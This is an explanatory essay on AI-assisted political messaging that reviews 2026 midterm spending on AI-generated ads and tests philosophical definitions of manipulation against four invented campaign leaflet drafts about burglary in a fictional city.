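# Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins in AI-assisted political messaging

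## How AI is used to write political messages

AI-assisted political messaging is the use of artificial intelligence to produce material meant to influence voters, such as leaflets, text messages, speeches, fundraising emails, and television and online advertisements. Most of the writing comes from large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write new text on request. A campaign manager can ask one for a 200-word leaflet on crime, get a usable draft within a minute, and then ask for a sharper one.

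Campaigns exaggerated, frightened people and quoted their opponents selectively long before AI. Persuasion is also an ordinary part of democratic life, since a candidate who wants votes has to change what people believe, feel or choose. Few would object to a candidate who does this by addressing people's judgement, whether with an argument or a stirring story. Manipulation usually means influence that falls short of that standard without using force or threats, though philosophers disagree about how to define it more exactly. AI changes who writes political messages and how much writing a small campaign can afford, and it involves at least one technology company in producing them.

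### From the brief to the voter

A message starts with a brief from the user, the person or campaign that asks for the message and later decides whether to publish it. The brief might call for a leaflet about crime that goes to homeowners and hurts the mayor. Software may already have shaped the brief. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes the growing popularity of EyesOver, a program that scans millions of social media sites a day for shifts in public sentiment. A campaign may therefore pick its subject based on the program's estimate of what people are angry about that week.

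The user then gives the brief to a drafting tool, the AI system that writes or rewrites the message. The tool can be a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or a product that a specialist firm sells to campaigns. The firm can pay for access to another company's model instead of training its own, then add what campaigns want, such as templates, a link to the voter list, and standing instructions that the model receives with every brief and that the user may never see. The developer is the company that trains the model underlying either kind of tool; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developer determines much of what the model will write or refuse through training and usage rules, but it does so well in advance and without a particular town or candidate in mind.

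The draft depends heavily on the brief. If the brief contains police figures, for example, the model can use them. If it doesn't, the model may look them up, where the tool allows that, leave them out, or give wrong ones. The campaign worker reads the draft and usually asks for another that is shorter, angrier or more local. After a few rounds, both have shaped the text, and it can be hard to tell whether a given sentence began with the campaign worker or the model.

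Once the user approves the text, it goes to a publisher or platform, such as a printer, broadcaster, phone network or social media company. Meta and X label certain AI-generated content, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. A printer would not normally ask whether a person or an AI wrote a leaflet.

At the end of the process, the voter sees only the finished message. A person reading a leaflet can't tell what the brief asked for, which figures the campaign had but left out, or how many other versions went to other people.

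The chain is often shorter than this. In a council race, the whole campaign staff may be one volunteer with a chatbot subscription, with no specialist firm involved. In a Senate race it is longer, because consultants do much of the work for the candidate. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, says AI appeals to consultants partly because they work to election deadlines. Republicans told Axios that AI-generated ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. The party's Senate campaign committee also uses AI to analyse data and find new small donors.

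### Fixed texts, variants and conversations

The simplest use of a drafting tool is to write a single text that is the same for every recipient. Greenwood lists ad scripts and fundraising emails among the things political professionals now draft or refine this way. The user can read the whole text before it goes out, and a journalist or the opposing candidate can read it afterwards.

A second use is to produce many variants of a message for different audiences. Campaigns have long sent one letter to pensioners and another to parents, but the time it took to write each version kept the number down. A model greatly reduces that time. If a campaign sorts its voters into 20 groups and wants five versions to try on each, a staff member could still read all 100 texts in an afternoon. If it wants a separate version for each of 50,000 households, nobody will read them all, and the user approves only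 a template and perhaps a sample. Voters also cannot easily see the versions their neighbours receive, so a claim that would draw a rebuttal if it appeared on a billboard may go unanswered.

The third use is live conversation, in which a chatbot on a website or an automated voice on the phone talks with voters directly. The text is written only after the voter has said something, so the user approves instructions ("stress the mayor's record on crime, stay polite") and leaves the wording to the model. The model can choose its next argument based on the voter's last answer. A good human canvasser can do this too, but only with one voter at a time. The exchange can be examined later only if someone kept a record.

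These differences affect how campaign messages can be checked. A campaign can take its time checking a fixed leaflet before printing it. With thousands of variants, the check has to be at least partly automatic, and a conversation with a voter has to be checked as it happens.

### The scale of use in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first US elections with large spending on AI-generated ads. The most detailed public count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks political advertising. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the totals for May and early September, and its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) gives the spending total for October. Greenwood reports how many ads that October total covers and what share of them carried a disclaimer saying they used AI.

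| Date of count | AI-generated ads found | Estimated spending | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | no figure |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| Through October 11, 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 73% |

The same group had found less than $50,000 in spending for the whole 2024 cycle. Spending kept rising after October 11. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports a total from the journalism institute Poynter, published about a week after the vote.

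Republican advertisers accounted for 81% of the 220 ads in the October count and Democrats for 12%, with the rest from independents and issue groups. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, attributes the gap to the Republican Party's more favourable view of the technology. In his account, campaigns adopt new methods slowly because they worry about how their supporters will react, and Republican campaigns had less reason to worry.

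Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, cites an estimate of more than $10 billion for all campaign advertising in the cycle, so the $137 million is less than 1.4% of the total. The tally includes any video made at least partly with AI, which Rogelberg notes can mean anything from a stock shot of a handshake to the likeness of a candidate. Some of the 220 ads surely mislead, but the count also includes ads that used AI just to save the cost of a film crew.

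The Wesleyan Media Project's count of AI ads is nearly useless for measuring how often campaigns use AI to write messages. The group finds ads mainly by following news reports about AI ads, searching for disclaimers, and having staff watch for AI visuals and deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made footage of people doing or saying things that nobody ever recorded. It calls even its video total an undercount, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI use and many ads give no clear sign of it. AI-written text is even harder to identify. A paragraph that a model wrote and a campaign worker tidied up looks like any other, and reporters rarely write about where a leaflet's wording came from. An ad with human actors and an AI-written script would most likely never enter the database.

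Political professionals' own reports are the closest thing to a measure of how much AI is used to write messages. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, which Greenwood describes, 83% of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier, and nearly half used them several times a day. These figures cover data analysis and voice-overs as well as writing, so they don't show what share of campaign text AI drafted. But such frequent use makes it very likely that AI-written messages reached far more voters than the 220 videos alone would suggest.

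The same association's foundation also asked likely voters what they would accept. Ninety-five per cent called it unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and 84% objected even to an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate. Much campaign writing, however, uses real events, numbers and remarks, and opinions about it are likely to be much more divided.

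### The Alder City leaflet

An invented case lets readers compare such messages with the facts held fixed. Alder City has 50,000 households, and its mayor, Lind, is running for re-election. The police recorded 400 burglaries there in 2019, 250 in 2021 and 330 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about one burglary for every 150 households. Asked about the city budget, Lind said, "We could cut night patrols, but that would be a mistake."

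A challenger asks an AI drafting tool for a leaflet against Lind about burglary. The brief includes the three police figures and Lind's full sentence. The tool returns four drafts, each ending with a request to vote for the challenger.

- Draft A opens with the story of a real burglary victim in Alder City and then prints all three figures, for 2019, 2021 and 2025.
- Draft B has a single statistic as its headline: burglaries are up 32% since 2021. (The rise from 250 to 330 is 80 burglaries, and 80 is 32% of 250.)
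- Draft C has a question across the top: "Will your home be next?"
- Draft D prints a quotation beside Lind's name: "We could cut night patrols."

The challenger can send any of the four drafts to the printer, or ask the tool for a fifth. Which drafts, if any, would manipulate readers, and what test should we use to decide? Could a person or a program apply that test before a draft goes out? If a leaflet that fails the test reaches 50,000 letterboxes anyway, does responsibility lie with the challenger who chose it, the firm that sold the tool, or the developer that trained the model?

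## What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers usually place manipulation between coercion and rational persuasion. Coercion works by force or threats, as when a robber demands a wallet. Rational persuasion works only by giving reasons and evidence that the audience can assess. Much influence is neither, and most of it is harmless, such as smiling at a clerk to get better service or dressing up for a job interview. If all such influence counted as manipulation, every moving campaign speech would be manipulative. A definition therefore needs some further feature to distinguish manipulation, such as a guilt trip, from harmless influence.

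Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) dates the first philosophical papers on the meaning of manipulation to the 1970s and describes the field as still in its infancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in March 2026) collects the main proposals and tests them on everyday tactics such as exaggerating, nagging, sulking, inducing guilt and playing up a fear. A good definition should cover most of these tactics without counting a smile as manipulation.

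### The rival definitions

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence: the target is unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. In a longer version, which Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, quotes, the manipulator also acts intentionally and exploits weak points in the way the target makes decisions. The political theorist Alan Ware had proposed something similar in 1981, with four conditions that Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, sets out. A manipulates B when

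- A succeeds in changing B's values, choices or reasons for choosing;
- A restricts or "structures" B's alternatives, for instance by withholding information;
- B doesn't know, or doesn't understand, how A is affecting the choice; and
- people would normally hold a moral agent in A's position responsible for the results.

Defining manipulation as hidden influence is most convincing when someone leaves something out, because a voter can't allow for a statistic she has never heard of. The definition does badly with pressure that everyone can see. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill imagines a father, Mike, who wants his daughter Janice to cancel a holiday in Brazil. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she may understand exactly what he is doing.

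Gregory Whitfield (2020) responds to such cases by defining manipulation by hidden intentions instead of hidden influence. On his account, manipulators obscure their aims and can deny them. That doesn't help much with politics. In 1964, Lyndon Johnson's campaign ran the "Daisy" advertisement, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, would start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a prime example of manipulation, yet as Noggle points out, nobody could have doubted that its makers wanted votes.

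Robert Goodin's *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) defines manipulation as deceptive interference that goes against the target's "putative will", meaning what the target would have chosen without it. A lie about a candidate that turns a supporter into an opponent meets both conditions. Oddly, a false leaflet that only motivates people who already meant to vote against Mayor Lind wouldn't count, because it doesn't go against their will. The deception condition also looks too narrow. Noggle finds nothing deceptive in the Daisy advertisement's appeal to fear, but this is debatable because the hint about Goldwater may have misled people. A child who nags for ice cream is a clearer example of manipulation without deception.

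In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle offered a broader account in which deception is one of several forms of manipulation. He described ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks there is reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to whatever matters most in the situation. Manipulation is the attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals. Misdirecting someone's attention therefore counts as manipulation even when all their beliefs are true. The standard example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who gives Othello a false belief about his wife and then makes him suspicious and enraged. Emotional influence is not manipulative on this account when it brings someone closer to the ideals, as when a person makes a friend properly afraid of a danger the friend has underestimated.

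Barnhill thinks this is nearly right but too broad, and gives two invented examples about President George W. Bush. In one, Dick Cheney wins approval for his policies by flattering Bush's image of himself as a cowboy who makes tough decisions. In the other, Karl Rove tells Bush that looking tough will help him get re-elected. Both men may be pulling Bush away from moral ideals, but only Cheney seems to manipulate him, since Rove just appeals to his self-interest. So Barnhill adds that falling short of ideals must typically be against the target's own interest. Sunstein objects that a salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car that the buyer ends up loving.

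Neither version easily accounts for emotional blackmail. If a friend really will sulk for a month unless you give in, you have a reason to give in. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that doing so need not violate any norm of belief or desire.

Claudia Mills (1995) argues that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. Her account fits politics well because most political messages at least appear to give reasons. But people can also manipulate without giving reasons. In another of Barnhill's examples, a house seller bakes cookies before a viewing so that the smell will make buyers keener.

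People can also manipulate others with good reasons. Moti Gorin imagines James, who will inherit money from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes that a life without God isn't worth living, so James gives him the best available arguments for atheism, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, which he does. The arguments are sound enough, and Jacques reasons carefully throughout. In Gorin's political example, a politician who cares nothing for the environment gives voters excellent arguments for protecting it because she has noticed that they care about it. Jongepier and Klenk treat this as manipulation. It is a much weaker example than the first, since the voters end up with good arguments and possibly the policy they wanted.

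Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. In their example, a patient takes a medicine after the doctor has made it clear that refusal would be upsetting. The patient is neither convinced nor quite forced. This view accounts for nagging and sulking. But Iago manipulates Othello without pressing him to do anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most writers on pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Pressure matters little for print, because a leaflet can't react to a reader's refusal. It could matter for a text message warning that the neighbours will learn who stayed at home on election day.

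In his 2025 book, Noggle tries to explain both trickery and pressure in terms of mistakes. Someone who is tricked makes the mistake of adopting a false belief or an unfitting emotion. Someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, as when the parent knows that the ice cream is a bad idea and buys it anyway. Noggle restated the theory in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), and he and Cohen criticised each other's views in the Journal of Practical Ethics. The explanation of pressure is the most open to doubt. Faden's patient might sensibly decide that staying on good terms with the doctor is worth taking a pill, and then it's hard to say what the mistake was.

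In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Michael Klenk (2022) defines manipulation as choosing a means of influence because it is effective, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. He compares this with Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, which is speech by someone who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether it is true. The definition covers guilt trips, charm, lies and James's arguments for atheism, and it doesn't require ill will.

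The view that careless influence is manipulation may cover too much. Cohen, arguing against a related proposal of Gorin's, gives the example of a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder at a difficult moment. People give the pat because it helps, but it reveals no reasons. Jongepier and Klenk leave open whether careless influence is manipulation only where people owe each other some care about reasons. With that condition, the pat would not count as manipulation, but a campaign's careless influence probably still would, since a candidate asking for someone's vote surely owes that person some care about reasons.

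Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Felicia Ackerman (1995) listed features associated with it, including deviousness, subtlety, ulterior motives, omitted information and making it awkward to say no, and argued that no single one is necessary or sufficient. No one can say exactly which combinations are enough, either. Cohen develops this idea in a 2025 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Cohen holds that cases of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees and are linked by the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism.

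The best argument for this view is Cohen's pair of nearly identical cases. David wants to meet Dina's friend, who will probably come to a party if Dina does. In the first case, Dina asks David whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her about the useful contacts she would make there. In the second, he gives her the same truthful advice, but he seeks her out and knows that she is attracted to him. Cohen considers only the second case manipulative, and no existing definition refers to who started the conversation.

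Barnhill admits that Ackerman's view tempts her, and jokes that she'll adopt it once critics have raised seventeen counterexamples to her own. But the view is hard to apply in practice. Knowing that a leaflet somewhat resembles manipulation is little help to a campaign worker who has to accept or reject it on a deadline.

### The definitions applied to the Alder City drafts

The table assumes that the challenger has read the draft, knows all three burglary figures and Lind's full sentence, and wants votes.

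| Manipulation is ... | A: victim's story, all three figures | B: "up 32% since 2021" | C: "Will your home be next?" | D: "We could cut night patrols" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Ware) | No | Yes, if readers couldn't easily find the 2019 figure | No, the appeal is in plain view | Yes |
| Deception against the target's will (Goodin) | No | Yes, if it misleads readers and changes their votes | Doubtful | Yes, if it changes votes |
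| Faulty beliefs or emotions, or mistakes (Noggle, Barnhill) | No | Yes, if readers infer a record high | Yes, if the fear is excessive | Yes |
| Bad reasons disguised as good (Mills) | No | Yes | Doubtful, since it hardly gives a reason | Yes |
| Pressure (Faden and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | Only if chosen purely because it works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
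| A family of similar cases (Ackerman, Cohen) | Slight resemblance | Some | Some | Strong |

Draft D uses Lind's own words to make readers believe the opposite of what Lind said. This is manipulation under nearly every definition, so we can reject the draft without deciding which definition is right.

Draft B is harder to judge because its only number is correct, so whether it manipulates depends on what readers conclude from that number. Sunstein gives a close parallel from public health, in which people are warned that failing to do something will triple their chance of dying from heart disease, when that chance is very small to begin with. He calls this highly manipulative. Draft B's 32% rise likewise gives the size of the change but leaves out the level, which is lower than in 2019.

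The definitions differ most on draft C. It conceals nothing, makes no claim and offers barely any reason, so three of them give little basis for calling it manipulative. On Noggle's account, whether it is manipulative depends on how much fear a risk of about one household in 150 deserves.

On Klenk's definition, even a leaflet as fair as Draft A is manipulative if the challenger picked it only because it tested well. That is a strange way to describe a document that gives readers everything they need, and the label makes more sense applied to the challenger than to the leaflet.

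### Bad by the speaker's standard or in fact

Suppose the challenger honestly believes that burglary is out of control and that the 2019 figure is too old to matter. They publish draft B with a clear conscience, and readers wrongly conclude that burglary is unusually high. Has the challenger manipulated anyone?

On Noggle's 1996 account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own ideals. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, reconstructs the argument by elimination. An objective standard looks unpromising because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or just annoyance, and about which facts are relevant to it. The target's own standard also fails, because influencers often don't know what it is and so couldn't tell whether they were manipulating. That leaves the influencer's standard, which also makes manipulation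 parallel to lying, where what counts is whether the speaker believes the statement. Noggle accepted the consequence that a racist who sincerely tries to spread racial fear isn't acting manipulatively.

Werner draws a hard-to-accept conclusion from the view that manipulating people means leading them away from what the manipulator believes is their ideal condition. He imagines a man called Egon who believes that other people's ideal condition is whatever serves Egon. Egon deceives people, frightens them and plays on their feelings, but on this view he never manipulates anyone, because he never leads them away from what he believes is ideal for them. The political version of Egon is the fanatic. If sincerity is a complete defence, a campaigner who mails out a leaflet and believes every smear in it can't be manipulating anyone, while a colleague who mails the same leaflet with private doubts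 can be.

Sunstein therefore prefers an objective standard, based on whether the target has actually fallen short of the ideals. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

Keith Dowding, a political theorist, approaches the matter from the other end, by asking what would guarantee that persuasion is clean. Noggle sets out his four conditions:

- The reasons that persuade the audience are the ones that persuaded the speaker.
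- The speaker wants to find the truth together with the audience, or to reach a real agreement.
- Whatever arouses an emotion in the audience also aroused it in the speaker.
- The emotions that the speaker expresses are genuine.

A politician may fear immigration because immigrants could one day vote for the other party, yet teach voters to fear immigrants as criminals. This breaks the third condition because the politician and the voters are afraid for different reasons.

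Dowding offers these conditions as sufficient for clean persuasion, so a leaflet that fails them isn't necessarily manipulative. As requirements for campaigns, they would be far too demanding. Hardly any candidate is willing to be talked out of running, so almost every campaign fails the second condition. A campaign fails the first whenever it picks its subject because a program like EyesOver reports that people are angry about it. A challenger who is mainly interested in zoning but talks about burglary because voters care about it is doing something quite ordinary, particularly if the leaflet is draft A.

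Any test that depends on the speaker's beliefs also requires us to identify the speaker. Noggle raises this problem for accounts that define manipulation in terms of bad reasons: dozens of people may work on one advertisement, and it isn't clear whether the beliefs of the majority, the final decision-maker or the person on screen should count. AI drafting makes the problem worse. The tool picks 2021 as the baseline, a staff member likes the punchy headline, and the candidate approves a stack of proofs. Perhaps none of these people ever thought of the 32% as a bad reason, because none of them compared it with anything.

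The objective standard is better for judging messages when facts can settle the question. Police records show whether burglary is at a high regardless of what the challenger believes, though that belief still matters for judging the challenger. Noggle's worry about objectivity has more force for emotions and relevance. Werner observes that Noggle never considers a mixed view, with objective standards for some mental states and not for others. Such a view seems natural for politics. Under it, draft D would clearly count as manipulative, while draft C would remain in dispute for now.

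### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Marcia Baron (2014) asks readers to imagine someone apologising for having manipulated a friend without meaning to or noticing. The apology sounds odd, which suggests that manipulation is intentional. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements that one might draw from this. The general requirement is only that the manipulator must be a being that can form intentions. The specific requirement is that the manipulator must intend something in particular, such as making the target believe a falsehood.

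The specific requirement is harder to defend than the other. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents are an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Baron herself requires less than the odd apology might suggest. She thinks it is enough that the manipulator wants to get someone to do something and is reckless about how, even if the manipulator is unaware of having that aim.

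The intention requirement is hard to apply to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries out different content on people and keeps whatever most increases some behaviour, such as voting for a particular candidate. The algorithm may well settle on methods that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One philosophical response is to drop the intention requirement, and another is to keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates. Some philosophers speak of manipulation in a looser sense, or of "manipulation-like" influence. Others hold that influence is manipulative when it is exerted without concern for how it works, or blame a designer who didn't take enough care.

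Klenk suggests that the argument has been about the wrong party, because whether someone has been manipulated is a separate question from whether anyone acted manipulatively. If Iago turned out to be an android, whatever is wrong with Othello's belief would still be wrong with it. Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it. If Othello had come to distrust his wife because of a bad dream, the result would be tragic, but nobody would call it manipulation. On this proposal, voters can be manipulated without a manipulator, though much depends on what counts as an injustice. Applying it to draft D requires showing that voters are entitled not to have a mayor's words turned around on them. That seems right, but it's a moral claim that needs its own defence.

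AI drafting can combine all of this in one case. A volunteer who sincerely believes that Lind is weak on crime pastes police figures and press cuttings into a drafting tool, gets draft D back, and sends it to the printer without reading it. Thousands of people then believe that Lind wants to cut night patrols.

On several definitions, this isn't manipulation. Mills requires the manipulator to know that the reasons are bad, but the volunteer doesn't know what the reasons are. Noggle's 1996 account requires an attempt to lead readers astray, and there was none. For Susser and his co-authors, a manipulator must intentionally influence people covertly. Goodin requires deception, which is usually defined as intentionally causing false beliefs. The pressure account doesn't apply either, because no one pressured anyone.

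Other definitions give the opposite result, Klenk's most clearly. Whatever explains the volunteer's choice of that text, it can't be that the text revealed reasons to readers. Ware's conditions may also hold if the leaflet changes votes, because they concern what readers fail to understand and don't mention any intent to keep them from understanding it. The result under Barnhill's definition depends on the wording. The published version, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only influencing people so that they fall short of ideals, which the leaflet does. Her workshop draft includes the word "intentionally" and refers to the manipulator's own ideals, and under that wording the volunteer isn't manipulating anyone. The result under the mistake account similarly depends on whether the mistake must be intended, since the leaflet certainly works by inducing a mistake,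 but nobody set out to induce one. For Ackerman and Cohen the case is intermediate, because it involves concealment and a bad effect but no scheming.

Definitions that require a specific intention give people a reason not to check what they publish. Under these definitions, a volunteer who reads draft D, notices the missing half of the sentence and prints it anyway is a manipulator, but one who prints it without opening the file isn't. That is a good reason to apply Klenk's definition, or something like it, to people who publish machine-written text. How much blame the volunteer deserves, compared with the makers of the tool, is a separate question.

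### Manipulation that isn't wrong

Most philosophers separate the question of what manipulation is from the question of whether it is wrong. Allen Wood gives the main reason, which is that if "manipulation" simply meant wrongful influence, calling a leaflet manipulative would only say that it is wrong without explaining why. Critics do better to name a fact about the leaflet, such as the clause it left out, and then argue that this makes it wrong.

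Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. Suppose an interrogator can get a terrorist to reveal where a bomb is by playing on the terrorist's emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case like this to distinguish several views. On a hard-line view, the interrogator acts wrongly whatever the consequences. On a second view, manipulation is always a "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that it counts against an act but can be outweighed, for example by saving many lives. On a third, manipulation is presumed wrong, but some situations cancel the presumption altogether, as when an actor works on an audience's feelings or a footballer feints.

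The combined view, which Baron defends, is called presumptive wrongness. It holds that manipulation is wrong unless something cancels the presumption or outweighs the wrong. A footballer who feints has no reason to look for an honest alternative, because the presumption is cancelled. The interrogator's wrong is at most outweighed, so the interrogator should have made a straightforward request if it would have worked just as well.

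Some philosophers reject even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. Cohen argues in his book that manipulation isn't typically bad, because so much of it is ordinary social behavior, like calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation can go smoothly. His conclusion depends partly on his broad definition of manipulation. Sophie Gibert (2023) holds that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, it infringes some other right.

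An official who exaggerates a flood warning at three in the morning to get people out of their beds has a fair case for overriding the presumption against manipulation. The challenger in Alder City might try the same argument, on the ground that a second term for Lind would be a disaster. But Lind's supporters can say that about the challenger, and nearly every candidate believes something of the sort. If this excuse were accepted, the presumption would no longer protect voters during campaigns, when they most need it. Manipulation would also do harm even if the manipulated voters elected the better mayor. Democratic governments claim authority because citizens consented to them in elections, and Noggle explains the worry that manipulation undermines that consent.

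In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues for recognising a moral right now but is more cautious about a legal one, because a broad ban could be vague and cover too much. He suggests that lawmakers start with the most egregious practices, which doesn't require a finished theory. He tries out eight definitions in *Defining Manipulation*. The one he thinks may be best for policy and law covers influence that is meant to affect thought or action, involves no lies or deception, and doesn't respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He acknowledges that this definition is a bit too broad and still misses some cases.

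A rough definition is good enough if the law only has to pick out the worst practices. Sunstein's summary of the right not to be manipulated uses commercial examples, which he calls a form of theft: hidden terms, and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. Elsewhere he lists votes among the things that liars and deceivers try to take without consent, so the comparison could extend to elections. But nobody can identify a vote that draft B took in the way they can find a hidden fee on a bill.

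### The definitions in AI research

AI researchers have adopted parts of this literature. An early example is *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, including Susser. It distinguishes rationally persuasive AI output, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulative output, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. The part about biases and shortcuts comes from the idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, and the part about misrepresentation comes from the tradition that treats manipulation as trickery. The paper also proposes prompting language models to classify text as manipulative, which is one way to check more messages than people can read.

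The definition is useful because it describes the output, so nobody has to decide whether a language model intends anything. But the old difficulties remain. Draft A opens with the story of one burglary victim, and people tend to give a single vivid case more weight than they should. The story may exploit that bias, or it may help readers understand what a burglary is like. How a classifier labels it will depend on whoever wrote the classifier's instructions or labelled its examples.

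Defining manipulation only as the exploitation of biases leaves open which framings, or ways of presenting a fact, exploit people and which just inform them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Patients respond differently to the two, and the surgeon has to say something. Similarly, a drafting tool has to choose a starting year when it describes a change over time. Defenders of deliberate framing argue that what nobody can avoid can't be manipulative. The encyclopedia counters that exploiting an effect can be wrong even where producing some effect is unavoidable. Its example is a man on a packed underground train, where some bumping is inevitable, who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out through the closing doors.

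Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, face a related difficulty. Many of them want systems that help people get what they want without manipulating them. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes distinguishing counsel from manipulation as an unsolved problem in that field, because people's goals are unsettled and open to influence. Many voters have unsettled goals too. Goodin's test compares what a voter does with what the voter would have done otherwise, but an undecided voter in Alder City, a week before polling day, may not yet have a will that a leaflet could go against.

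## Emotional appeals and fear

Draft C, the Alder City leaflet headed "Will your home be next?", relies almost entirely on fear, and many people would reject it for that reason alone. In *Striking a Responsive Chord*, the political scientist Ted Brader (2005) describes critics who call ads that "appeal to emotion instead of reason" manipulative and poisonous to democratic decisions. If these critics are right, the challenger should drop draft A too, because it opens with a burglary victim's story.

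### Whether emotional appeals bypass reason

The critics' argument has three premises:

1. Legitimate persuasion works through people's capacity to weigh reasons.
2. An emotional appeal changes what people do by bypassing that capacity.
3. Influence that bypasses that capacity, without using force or threats, is manipulation.

The argument that emotional appeals are manipulative because they bypass reason depends on what "bypass" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines a strict and a loose sense of the word.

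In the strict sense, an influence bypasses reason if it produces behaviour without any input from deliberation. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as people commonly, and probably wrongly, imagine, with a message flashing by too fast to notice and causing the viewer to buy a Coke. The third premise looks right about a case like that, but in this strict sense the second premise is false of ordinary emotional appeals. A reader frightened by draft C can still ask whether burglary is common on their street, or whether the challenger would do any better than Mayor Lind.

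In the loose sense, an influence bypasses reason if it adds something other than a reason to a person's deliberation. Many emotional appeals do that, so the second premise is true in this sense, but the third is false because it would condemn far too many of them. So no single sense of "bypass" makes both premises true. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the body may give a smoker no new information, yet it isn't obviously manipulative. It may just get the smoker to take the danger seriously. The Golden Rule also works partly through feeling, since people apply it by imagining being on the receiving end of what they are about to do. Noggle adds the examples of Churchill's wartime speeches and appeals to sympathy for the disadvantaged.

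A critic could call the smoking pictures manipulative but justified because they save lives. This is consistent, but it makes the label useless to a campaign, because someone would still have to sort the acceptable emotional appeals from the unacceptable ones.

A more ambitious reply is that emotion and reason are not opposed. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defines fear as a pain or disturbance that comes from picturing some destructive or painful evil in the future. The evil has to be great and seem close. Everyone knows they will die, he points out, but this doesn't trouble people while death is far off. He also says that people who believe nothing can happen to them feel no fear. On this account, fear depends on how large, near and personal a danger seems. A person can be wrong about each of these, so a fear can be mistaken, much as a belief can.

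Aristotle also complains, early in the same book, that stirring up pity and anger in jurors has nothing to do with the facts of the case. One way to reconcile the passages is to read him as objecting only to emotions that distract jurors from the question before them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Aristotle's Rhetoric* explains that scholars also disagree about whether emotions in Aristotle always involve beliefs or sometimes just appearances. This disagreement matters for leaflets because a voter may know that burglary is rare and still lie awake remembering a picture of a smashed back door.

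The political theorist Sharon Krause argues in her book *Civil Passions* that people can't make practical decisions without feeling. In an account of the book for the website Rorotoko, she cites studies of patients with damage to brain regions associated with emotion. Many can reason well about the pros and cons of different options but can't settle on one. Krause still wants political judgement to be impartial, and she thinks citizens have to "civilize" their passions. She also argues that people can't be impartial unless they know what matters to others, which requires those others to speak up. A burglary victim who tells her story in a leaflet is speaking up in this way.

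The studies of patients suggest that people need some emotion to make choices, but they don't suggest that the fear in any particular campaign leaflet helps people choose better.

### A test for fitting emotions

If reason can include emotion, we need a way to tell which emotional appeals are legitimate. Noggle's idea that an emotion should be appropriate to the situation is a good start, but a campaign worker needs something more specific. The emotion that a message invites is fitting when

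- its object is real;
- the evidence supports what the message says or hints about that object;
- its strength matches the size of the matter, meaning how bad it is and how likely; and
- it bears on the choice that the message offers.

Suppose a leaflet warns that a town's tap water contains lead and asks people to vote out a councillor. If there is no lead, people fear something that isn't there. If the only evidence is one faulty test from years ago, the fear is unsupported. If the lead level is a hundredth of the legal limit, alarm is out of proportion to the danger. And if the council has no power over the water supply, even a well-founded fear is no reason to vote against the councillor.

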